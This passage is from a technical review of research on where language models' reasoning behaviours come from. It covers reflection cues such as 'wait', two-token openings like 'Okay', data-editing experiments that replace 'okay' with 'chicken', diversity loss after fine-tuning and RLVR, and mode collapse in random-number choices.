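Shah and colleagues also gave each checkpoint its own failed attempts, again followed by "Wait,". They kept only the questions that every checkpoint of the same size got wrong, so the remaining questions were hard and some test sets were small (50 to 113 questions for GSM8K-Platinum). The table compares the results with those for planted errors. "Correlation" means correlation with the logarithm of training compute.

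| Task | Checkpoints correcting a planted error (of 40) | Checkpoints correcting an error of their own (of 40) | Correlation, correcting planted errors | Correlation, correcting own errors | Correlation, acknowledging own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, find the input | 31 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, predict the output | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
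| GSM8K | 40 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

On most tasks, admissions of error increased with pre-training much more reliably than repairs did. This is partly due to the selection of questions, because any question that a better checkpoint could solve at the first attempt had already been excluded. But models also seem to learn the wording of an admission before they learn to correct the error. The admissions were probably undercounted. When checked against human labels on three of the tasks, DeepSeek-V3, which was used to identify admissions, was nearly always right when it reported one but missed between 25% and 40% of them.

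In each of these trials the researchers supplied the "Wait,", so the results don't show that a base model checks its own work unprompted. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured how often models reflect without a cue. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in about 0.6 per cent of its responses, which would be three responses if it gave one per problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which Zhu and colleagues treat as its fine-tuned counterpart, reflected in almost all of its responses.

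Zhu and colleagues then tried to induce reflection in the base model. They had the fine-tuned model solve a problem, cut its reasoning just before it wrote "wait", and gave the base model the part before the cut as input. The base model now reflected in 18.6 per cent of cases. They take this as evidence that pre-training had already produced a latent ability to reflect.

Both figures are counts of keywords. A response counts as reflective if it contains "wait", "recheck", "reconsider", "try again" or any of about a dozen similar expressions. Zhu and colleagues' example of spontaneous reflection is a numbered list whose eighth step begins "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences". The response ends with the answer 2, but the correct answer is 504. So the base model does produce reflective wording unprompted, at a very low rate, but the 0.6 per cent doesn't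 measure how often the reflection improves the answer.

The 18.6 per cent is also hard to interpret. The inserted reasoning is in the fine-tuned model's chatty style ("Okay, so I need to convert"), which makes "wait" more likely to come next whatever the mathematics. It also stops just before the fine-tuned model questioned its own working. In one example the fine-tuned model has just written 3/0, and its next words are "Wait, division by zero?" A base model that continues in the same way may be responding to the mathematical problem, or it may be continuing the style. Cutting the same reasoning at points where the fine-tuned model carried on without questioning it would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment does show that a behaviour with a rate below 1 per cent can become roughly 30 times as common with no change to the weights, and that even then it stays far below the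 fine-tuned model's rate.

### Less variety than the training text

A behaviour may be rare in a base model because it is rare in the training text, or because the model produces it less often than it appears in that text. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared three families of models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with the text they were trained on. They had the models continue prefixes of three to five tokens from the training text for two to four tokens, and compared these continuations with the ones in the text.

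The obvious measure would be the entropy of the continuations of each prefix, but a training corpus seldom has enough continuations of any one prefix to estimate it. Wu and Farnia instead pool 20,000 pairs of prefix and continuation and use the relation

$$H(Y\mid X)=H(X,Y)-H(X)$$

where X is the prefix and Y the continuation. They compute both terms from the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a piece of text. The exponential of the result is roughly the number of distinguishably different continuations, after allowing for the variety of the prefixes:

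| Model | Training text | Sampling from the full probabilities | Nucleus sampling | Always the most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

Nucleus sampling narrows the output by design, because it draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. The relevant column is therefore the one for sampling from the full probabilities, which adds no narrowing. In that column, the models still fall 8 to 12 per cent short of their training text. Wu and Farnia report that a substantial gap remains in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

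Base models therefore lose some of the variety of writing in their data before any post-training. How far this extends to reasoning is unclear. The gap shrinks as the prefix gets longer. For OLMo with 64-token continuations, the average gap across the three ways of generating text falls from 49.8 with an 8-token prefix to 27.8 with a 32-token one. A mathematics problem is usually longer than that, so the gap may be small by the time a model starts to solve it. Like token entropy, the measure doesn't distinguish the loss of a method from the loss of a turn of phrase. Some of the missing variety was present in the models' samples but had too little weight. When Wu and Farnia drew ten continuations per prefix and reweighted them, the effective number rose by 3 to 4 per cent without any new text.

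Older work points the other way. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reports that the entropy of each generated word drifts upward as the text gets longer, in GPT-2 and in an earlier type of network. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern: entropy matches the model's log loss (its average surprise at real text) in the early steps and later exceeds it. Too much entropy tends to make text incoherent, and too little tends to make it repetitive. The older result doesn't strictly contradict Wu and Farnia's, because it concerns the model's uncertainty about the next word deep into a long text, while they measure differences in content over at most 64 tokens. But the claim that base models are narrower than their data is safe only for short continuations and the kind of measure Wu and Farnia use.

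### Where "wait" comes from

Synthetic thinking text in mid-training may help explain why reflection is rare in Qwen2.5 but common in other base models. Kou and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 7B used the word "wait" in its responses to MATH-500 at different stages of training. The word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pre-training stage, 4.03 times after mid-training, which included synthetic thinking text, and 4.94 times in the finished base model. After mid-training, it nearly always came at the start of a sentence.

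The timing suggests that the training data caused the increase, but the same stage also raised accuracy on these problems from 0.1 to 35.7 per cent. A model that solves almost none of them may not produce the kind of working in which "wait" would appear, so part of the increase could come from learning to attempt the problems at all. Other models do fit the data explanation. MiMo-7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base, whose pre-training mixtures include reasoning data, use the word 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.16 for the base model of OLMo 2 7B. Qwen2.5-32B didn't use it in 424,454 tokens.

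Reinforcement learning rarely introduces the word "wait" by itself. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that applied RLVR directly to base models that did not already use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 models from bases without the word used it regularly. When a base model already used it, the result depended on the training recipe. The released RLVR run on Olmo 3 raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4, while a run from the same base with no KL penalty lowered it slightly.

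Kou and colleagues stress that they measured a word, not reflection itself, and that a model can reflect without using that word. They also found that automatic judges of reflection can be wrong. By one judge's labels, the share of sentences revising earlier work fell from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent between the Olmo 3 base model and the RLVR version, which would suggest that tuning removes reflection. Human experts labelling the same 60 sentences found a rise, from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent after weighting.

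Other models' traces are a likely source of Olmo 3's "wait", given when it appeared in training. Shah and colleagues' checkpoints are better evidence of what a model learns from human text, because they predate mid-training and were trained mainly on web text. However, most of their reflections followed a "Wait," that the researchers had supplied.

For many models, nobody outside the developer can tell whether pre-training included reasoning traces. Kou and colleagues note that Qwen3's technical report describes a pre-training stage with extra synthetic and reasoning data but doesn't make clear whether this included traces. A model that rarely writes "wait" may still have been trained on them. Nvidia fine-tuned OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B on traces, yet it starts its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and hardly ever writes "wait". The problem is likely to grow, since *Understanding the Role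 of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in favour of adding reasoning data before post-training.

### Tracing reasoning to documents

Knowing the stage at which a behaviour appears narrows down its source to some billions or trillions of tokens. Influence functions try to go further, to individual documents. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. The direct method would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare, which is impossible for millions of documents. The estimate uses only the trained model:

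$$I(x)=-\nabla_{\theta}f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta}L(x,\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of a response, and L is the model's loss on document x. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction. A positive score means extra training on the document would make the response more probable.

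Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pre-training documents for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation.

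For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's, and Wikipedia and trivia were prominent sources. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. The top documents tended to show how to do that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a document that calculates a slope in code or mathematical notation. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were among the most influential about ten times as often as expected by chance. Code was over-represented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, so some of it made the correct working less probable.

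A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Control questions with similar wording but no reasoning mostly didn't show this. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn a procedure from many examples and apply it, rather than retrieving an answer. However, their influence score, I(x), is an approximation that treats the attention layers as fixed. They scored only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, so they can't rule out that rare documents outside the sample matter more. They also took the responses from instruction-tuned versions of the models but left the fine-tuning data out of the analysis. To check the scores, they deleted influential examples and retrained, and accuracy fell more than after random deletions, but this check used fine-tuning data.

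The tasks also limit what we can conclude about exploratory and diagnostic reasoning. Finding a slope takes one known formula, and Ruis and colleagues chose problems that the models already solved at least 80 per cent of the time. The result explains how a model could learn to produce tidy derivations by training on them, but it doesn't show whether forum threads full of false starts teach a model to try several approaches.

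Newer attribution work comes closer to that question, though only for fine-tuning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to SFT data and reports that exploratory passages in long reasoning traces consistently improve performance. It makes the same simplification about attention layers. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A high influence score for a StackExchange thread is a reason to suspect that such threads matter, but confirming it requires retraining the model with more or fewer of them.

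## Experiments that change the training data

Retraining a model on edited text is a more direct test than computing an influence score. If two runs start from the same weights and use the same documents in the same order, apart from one edit, the edit is the likely cause of any large difference between the resulting models. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers use small models or repeat only the last part of training.

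The most detailed example concerns the opening of a response, and it starts from what an opening does in an unedited model.

### Two tokens at the start of a response

Wang and colleagues split the probability of a response into an opening and a continuation, and measured how much the opening alone contributes. They gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B the MATH-500 problems and wrote the first two tokens of each response themselves. The first was a full stop with a blank line, which completes the last sentence of the prompt, and the second was "Okay". Accuracy rose from 42 to 78 per cent. Olmo 3 RL-Zero, the same base model after RLVR, reaches 75 per cent. Every prompt already asked for a step-by-step solution, so the gain doesn't come from an instruction to reason.

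The table also includes results on GSM8K, AIME 2024 (the 30 problems of an American mathematics competition), and HumanEval (a set of programming tasks). All figures are percentages.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | Base with opening, pass@1 | RL-Zero, pass@1 | Base, pass@16 | Base with opening, pass@16 | RL-Zero, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
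| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 68.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 94.5 |

Given 16 attempts, the base model solves 94 per cent of MATH-500 without the two-token opening. Adding the opening hardly changes which of these problems the model can solve, but makes it solve them much more reliably. On the harder AIME problems, RL-Zero still does much better than the base model does with the opening, so reinforcement learning seems to have added something there that the two tokens don't supply.

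The opening also changes the kind of reasoning. Phrases that announce a check appear in 97 per cent of responses that start with "Okay" and 5 per cent of those that start with "To". The "To" responses tend to read like a textbook. When the response starts with "Answer", the model may skip the reasoning altogether. One problem asks how many students attend a school if two-thirds of them is 834. The model answers 1,002 after "Answer", but after "Okay" it works through the fractions for 335 tokens and gets the correct answer, 1,251.

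### Choosing the opening without answers

If Wang and colleagues had picked the opening that scored best on the test, the result would mean much less. Their method doesn't use correct answers at all. They first list the 20 one- or two-token openings that the base model itself finds most probable, averaged over 100 training problems. For each opening c they then sample 16 responses to each of 30 problems and see how far the final answers agree. They choose

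$$c^*=\arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}H\!\left(\hat p_c(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

where D is the set of 30 problems and H is the entropy, in bits, of the final answers to problem x, which is lower when more of them agree. For Olmo 3 7B the average is 1.46 bits with no opening and 0.44 with the chosen one. When Wang and colleagues later scored 500 openings against the correct answers, the chosen one came within 1.1 percentage points of the best.

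Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, though. For Llama 3.1 8B, the candidate with the most agreement was the token that ends the text.

Length doesn't account for the gain from "Okay", although the "Okay" responses are longer, at 6,700 tokens on average against 4,800. Some openings lead to responses twice as long as the "Okay" ones but score below the base model with no opening, and ten random openings scored between 27 and 47 per cent. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses at the same number of tokens and graded them again, "Okay" was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

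### Opening from one model, continuation from the other

RLVR raised the probability of the useful opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in a 300-step run on Olmo 3 7B. To test whether the continuation had improved too, Wang and colleagues had one model write the opening and the other finish the response. For this test, they defined the opening as everything up to the first blank line, plus the next two tokens.

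| Opening written by | Continuation written by | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | Base | 77.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |

The base model does as well as the RL model when it continues from the RL model's opening, and the RL model does little better than the base model when it continues from the base model's opening. On these problems, nearly all of the gain from RLVR comes from how the response starts.

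That gain can be specific to one prompt. An RLVR-trained version of Olmo 3 32B solves 89.7 per cent of MATH-500 with the prompt it was trained on, but only 54.3 per cent with a differently worded one. Adding "Okay" after a blank line raises the score with the second prompt to 92.4 per cent. RLVR had taught this model to start its answers well only with the training prompt, although it could continue well from a good start with either prompt.

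The effect depends on the model. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried on Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy above 2 per cent. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 18.7 per cent, but adding the openings as well lowered it slightly. Because they studied RLVR applied directly to a base model, they caution that a longer post-training pipeline may add capabilities that no short opening brings out.

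### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

"Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. This could explain why the word works, but it could also be a coincidence, or "okay" could have some natural link to careful thought. Wang and colleagues went back to the last checkpoint before mid-training and trained it three times on a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training data, with the same document order and random seed:

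- The base mix was the original text.
- In the rename mix, "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere.
- The redirect mix was the rename mix with one more change. In a collection of short question-and-answer documents, "Okay," replaced the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs.

They then tested each model on MATH-500, opening the response with a blank line followed by each word in turn. The models were less accurate throughout than the released model, which had ten times as much mid-training.

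| Opening | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

When its response to a factorisation problem began with "Chicken", the base-mix model invented a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The rename-mix model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. In other contexts, the rename-mix model still used "chicken" to mean a bird or food.

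"Okay" still improved accuracy after mid-training, even though the mid-training data no longer contained the word. This may be because it already improved accuracy before mid-training. But the word's absence from the data suppressed the model's own use of it. The probability that the model would write "Okay" after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, a factor of 300,000.

The redirect mix did remove the effect. After "Okay", the model ignored the problem it was given and wrote a new quiz question. But the same weights solved 40 per cent of the problems after "Chicken", so someone who tested the model only with "Okay" could wrongly conclude that it had lost the ability to solve them. A failed prefill with one opening is therefore weak evidence of erasure, even when that opening used to work very well.

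The result also appears in larger and smaller versions of the experiment. With the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, accuracy after "Chicken" is 76.9 per cent with the renamed data and 18.2 per cent with the original. In SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, reasoning traces made up only 0.55 per cent of the tokens in the last training stage. Replacing "Okay" with "Chicken" at about 1,500 places in 1.7 million documents still raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 1.1 to 11.7 per cent. Replacing a phrase used in instructions can have the same effect. After Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in Olmo's data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" gave 17 per cent accuracy, up from 6, while "Think step by step" gave 15.

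The experiment doesn't explain why accuracy with no opening rose from 13.8 to 23.3 per cent in the rename mix, or why it also rose in the 100-billion-token run. There is no obvious reason why renaming a word should help a model that is left to start as it likes. Some of the increase may be chance, since there was only one run per mix, but it is too small to account for the 35-point rise after "Chicken".

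The edits show that associations in the training text determine which words trigger reasoning. All three mixes contain the same traces, so the edits don't show where the reasoning itself comes from.

### Adding the behaviours themselves

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues changed how much of certain kinds of reasoning a model's training data contained. They first compared two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at similarly low accuracy, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

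Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' responses: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), subgoal setting, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, and even Llama 3.1 70B rarely backtracked.

To test whether this was the cause, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen when the examples included backtracking, even if every example ended in a wrong answer. When the examples contained an empty chain of thought, or one of normal length filled with placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent. So neither correct solutions nor extra length can explain the improvement.

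Some of these runs also show that training can stop a model from displaying a behaviour. Qwen stopped using the four behaviours after fine-tuning on empty chains of thought. When Llama's training examples contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the examples combined that behaviour with backtracking alone. Whether reinforcement learning suppresses a behaviour therefore depends partly on which other behaviours the model can use.

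The earlier examples came from a tuned model and covered one game, so Gandhi and colleagues turned to pre-training text. They classified 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were uncommon even there. They then built two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents with many of these behaviours and one from documents with few. A Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions with thoughts and answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama trained on the first set matched Qwen, while Llama trained on the second improved only a little.

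This is good evidence that the content of pre-training data affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. A language model rewrote both sets in the same way, so the format can't explain the difference. But documents with backtracking may differ from the others in other ways, such as containing harder problems. The experiment also doesn't show that human text would have the same effect without rewriting.

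Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that some of these behaviours may be necessary for a model to benefit from longer reasoning, but that is harder to establish. Kou and colleagues found large gains from RLVR in models that never started using the word "wait", although a model can backtrack without that word. Qwen at first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" during its Countdown training, but late in training it tried one combination after another until one worked. Verification had declined, as measured by explicit checks, but the model was still exploring.

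*OctoThinker* (2025) describes a similar intervention on a much larger scale. During reinforcement learning, Llama models tended to give a final answer too early and to repeat themselves. Training them first on another 200 billion tokens of high-quality text, and then on worked reasoning, made them suitable starting points for reinforcement learning. But including long chains of thought in the second stage made the later reinforcement learning less stable.

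### Competing formats in a known mixture

Llama and Qwen were both trained on trillions of tokens that outsiders can't inspect. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The training text combined general mathematical documents with up to three collections of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM has short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in prose. Zhao and colleagues then applied RLVR with GSM8K problems and counted how often each format appeared in the models' answers.

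A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections switched to writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs during its first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose most. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some prose solutions, pass@1 ended up about the same, and pass@64 held steady.

Reinforcement learning usually made the most accurate solution format dominant, but it can also suppress that format in favour of a less accurate one. One model began with 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format, and switched to TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then pre-trained another model with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1. Its initial shares were similar and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but it switched to OpenMathInstruct1 and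 ended with lower accuracy than the first model.

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum doesn't predict such a complete takeover. At the optimum, correct responses keep their original odds relative to each other, so with a weak penalty each format's share of the solutions to a problem is proportional to its initial share times its accuracy. If TinyGSM solutions were twice as accurate as the others, the shares above would give odds of 62 × 1 to 28 × 2, which is close to even. The models instead dropped one format almost entirely, probably because of how training proceeds, as in the toy examples of collapse under GRPO.

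Expert iteration, another training method, supports this view. Researchers sample many solutions from the model and fine-tune the original model on the correct ones. This produced only a mild shift towards one format, but it also produced lower accuracy than reinforcement learning.

Zhao and colleagues found that training refined how models used a format, as well as selecting between formats. A model that had seen only TinyGSM also improved, and its programs became more uniform, down to the choice of quotation marks. The 1-billion-parameter models got better at MATH-500 after training on the easier GSM8K, one of them from 33.4 to 43.6 per cent. We can't tell from their counts whether a model that has stopped writing prose solutions could still complete one if someone started it.

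### How much must pre-training supply?

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the structure of the problems. A program generates a network of quantities that depend on each other and turns it into a word problem, for example about animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Since the correct steps are known, a response counts as correct only if every step is right, which excludes the lucky guesses that usually inflate pass@k.

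They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, and then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on problems of various lengths. On problems of the length seen in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by as much as 42 per cent, but the reliable gains came from training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. These gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

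This helps to reconcile studies of RLVR on familiar mathematics, which tend to find that the model only becomes more reliable, with studies on unfamiliar tasks, which tend to find new abilities. It also fits the point that whole responses may be the wrong unit, since a 15-operation solution consists of operations the base model already knows well.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another, rarer setting. They varied the share of pre-training data that came from the rare setting, then applied reinforcement learning to both settings. When the share was zero or 0.1 per cent, the models didn't learn to solve longer problems in the rare setting. When it was 1 per cent, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. Many of the correct solutions to the hardest problems had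 a structure unlike those from the common setting, so the models weren't just copying familiar solutions with new nouns.

So a base model may not need to contain a complete reasoning pattern for reinforcement learning to produce it, as long as it has the parts. The 1 per cent threshold is less likely to apply to other models. If it is a share of tokens, it amounts to about 100 million tokens in this experiment, which can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the absolute amount. In a pre-training mix the size of Olmo 3's, even 0.04 per cent is more than 2 billion tokens.

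Mid-training can supply missing parts with less computation. With total computation fixed, splitting it between mid-training on 11- to 14-operation problems and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems. Spending most of the budget on reinforcement learning worked best for the hardest problems, while mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on the 11- to 14-operation problems.

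### Protecting variety during fine-tuning

Researchers can also change pre-training so that later tuning narrows the model less. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start from the same mixture idea as the theory of personas. Let z stand for what a response is about and y for its text. Ordinary SFT changes both the choice of z and the way the model writes about it. Springer and colleagues wanted to keep the first from pre-training and take only the second from SFT:

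$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p_{\text{pre}}(z\mid x)\;p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x,z)$$

To do this, they made z part of the text. Another language model labelled each passage of the pre-training documents with short tags, such as topic, domain, action, people and location, which were placed before the passage. A model trained on this text learns to write tags first and then a passage that fits them. The SFT responses also had tags in front of them, but the training loss excluded the tags, so SFT gave the model almost no direct training signal to change which tags it wrote. The finished model writes its own tags before each response.

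Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and had them write stories that begin "Once upon a time". They then measured the entropy of eight attributes of the stories, such as genre, location and the main character's name. Higher entropy means more varied stories.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pre-training | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
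| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotated pre-training and SFT | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same annotated model without writing tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Annotation closed 85 per cent of the gap that SFT had opened in the largest model ((8.30 − 6.88) / (8.56 − 6.88)), compared with 73 per cent in the smallest and 56 per cent in the middle one, so the share didn't rise steadily with size. Accuracy on standard tests hardly changed. On GSM8K, the largest annotated model scored 36.4 per cent and the ordinary one 35.4.

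The last row of the table is another case of suppression. Without the tags, the annotated model's stories are about as uniform as those of the ordinary tuned model. Its weights are the same as in the row above, so the variety is still in the network, and the tags give access to it. But the tags work well only if the model learned them in pre-training. A 1-billion-parameter model that was trained on the tags only from SFT onward scored 7.06.

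In a controlled experiment, Springer and colleagues made SFT datasets of equal size in which the stories covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied datasets wrote more varied stories. The variety of the dataset had much less effect on the annotated models. These results support the explanation with direct evidence that narrow examples cause narrow output, whereas comparisons between released models provide only indirect evidence.

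However, places and topics are not methods of reasoning. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags for a mathematics problem could name a proof strategy or a key idea, but they leave this to future work.

### Larger models and other subjects

Model size can change which format a model settles on. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM programs, while a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text settled on prose, even though prose was its rarest format at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM. One format took over in each model, and this may well happen in larger models too, but a small model is a poor guide to which pattern will survive in a larger one.

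Narrowing after SFT doesn't seem limited to small models. Springer and colleagues ran their story test on released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Story variety increased with model size among base models but mostly decreased with size among tuned ones. The two-token "Okay" opening also works on Olmo 3 32B, where it raises MATH-500 accuracy from 69.8 to 85.2 per cent with the RL-Zero prompt. RLVR reaches 89.7 per cent, so the opening recovers a smaller share of RLVR's gain than it does in the 7B model. The experiments that edited "okay" in the training data used models with at most 7 billion parameters.

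Most of this evidence also comes from mathematics, and the openings that help there do not help consistently even in programming. On HumanEval, the opening chosen for mathematics raises Olmo 3 7B's accuracy by about 20 points but lowers Qwen3-14B's by almost 4. Mathematics problems with a single checkable answer also leave out an important kind of diagnostic reasoning, which is asking for missing information. A Countdown puzzle or a GSM8K problem gives the solver everything it needs, so a model can gain from checking its work or trying another approach but not from asking a question.

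## Comparing the outputs of base and tuned models

Researchers give a base model and its tuned version the same prompts and compare the responses to test whether tuning makes a behaviour rarer. They do this to cover larger models and more varied tasks than the retraining experiments did, such as writing stories and answering questions of opinion. The results depend on how the researchers measure how varied the responses are and how they prompt the base model.

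### Early reports of mode collapse

Much of the early discussion goes back to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It described how text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3, repeatedly gave nearly the same output when many outputs would have been reasonable. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. janus attributed this to RLHF in the original title, but added a correction after learning that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT.

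A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and didn't find the preference for 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's next-token entropy wasn't consistently higher than the tuned models'. The post first used the wrong base model, but correcting this after commenters pointed it out changed little.

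One commenter objected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, because a model may have many options for each word and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter had generated a lot of poetry with these models and found the RLHF model by far the most repetitive. The follow-up's author had tried to compare whole responses using embeddings, but gave up because the embeddings put similar responses far apart. Later studies have run into the same difficulty.

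Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) measured the effect more systematically. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, in that study, RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single input and across inputs, but did not meaningfully change diversity in instruction following. So even the early evidence suggested that the effect depends on the task.

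### Choosing at random

The random-number prompt is still useful because the ideal behaviour is known, which is to choose every number with equal probability. It also resembles the choice a model faces in problem solving when several approaches look equally promising and it has to start with one.

A hundred sampled answers give only a rough picture of a model's preferences among a hundred numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probabilities directly instead. For each integer n, the calculation is

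$$P(n)=\sum_{v\in T(n)}P(v\mid\text{prompt})\times P(\text{stop}\mid\text{prompt},v)$$

where T(n) contains the usual token sequences for n, with and without a leading space. The second factor is the probability that the model stops after writing the number. Without it, the probability of "1" would include the cases where the model goes on to write "17". After rescaling these values to add up to 1, Ansari measured their total variation distance from a uniform choice:

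$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n)-\frac{1}{N}\right|$$

This is the share of the probability that one would have to move to make all N numbers equally likely.

Ansari found that the tuned model was further from uniform than the base model in all 15 pairs where both gave usable answers. For numbers up to 30, Gemma 3 4B's distance from uniform rose from 0.135 in the base model to 0.966 in the tuned one. A model that always picked the same number would score 1 − 1/30, or about 0.967, and the tuned Gemma model gives 17 a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places. The sampling settings don't explain this difference, since a common setting that cuts off unlikely tokens adds a median of only 0.035 to the distance.

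The base models continued a text with two worked examples, while the tuned models received a chat message and a reply that already began with "Answer: ". Some of the difference between their outputs could come from the prompt format.

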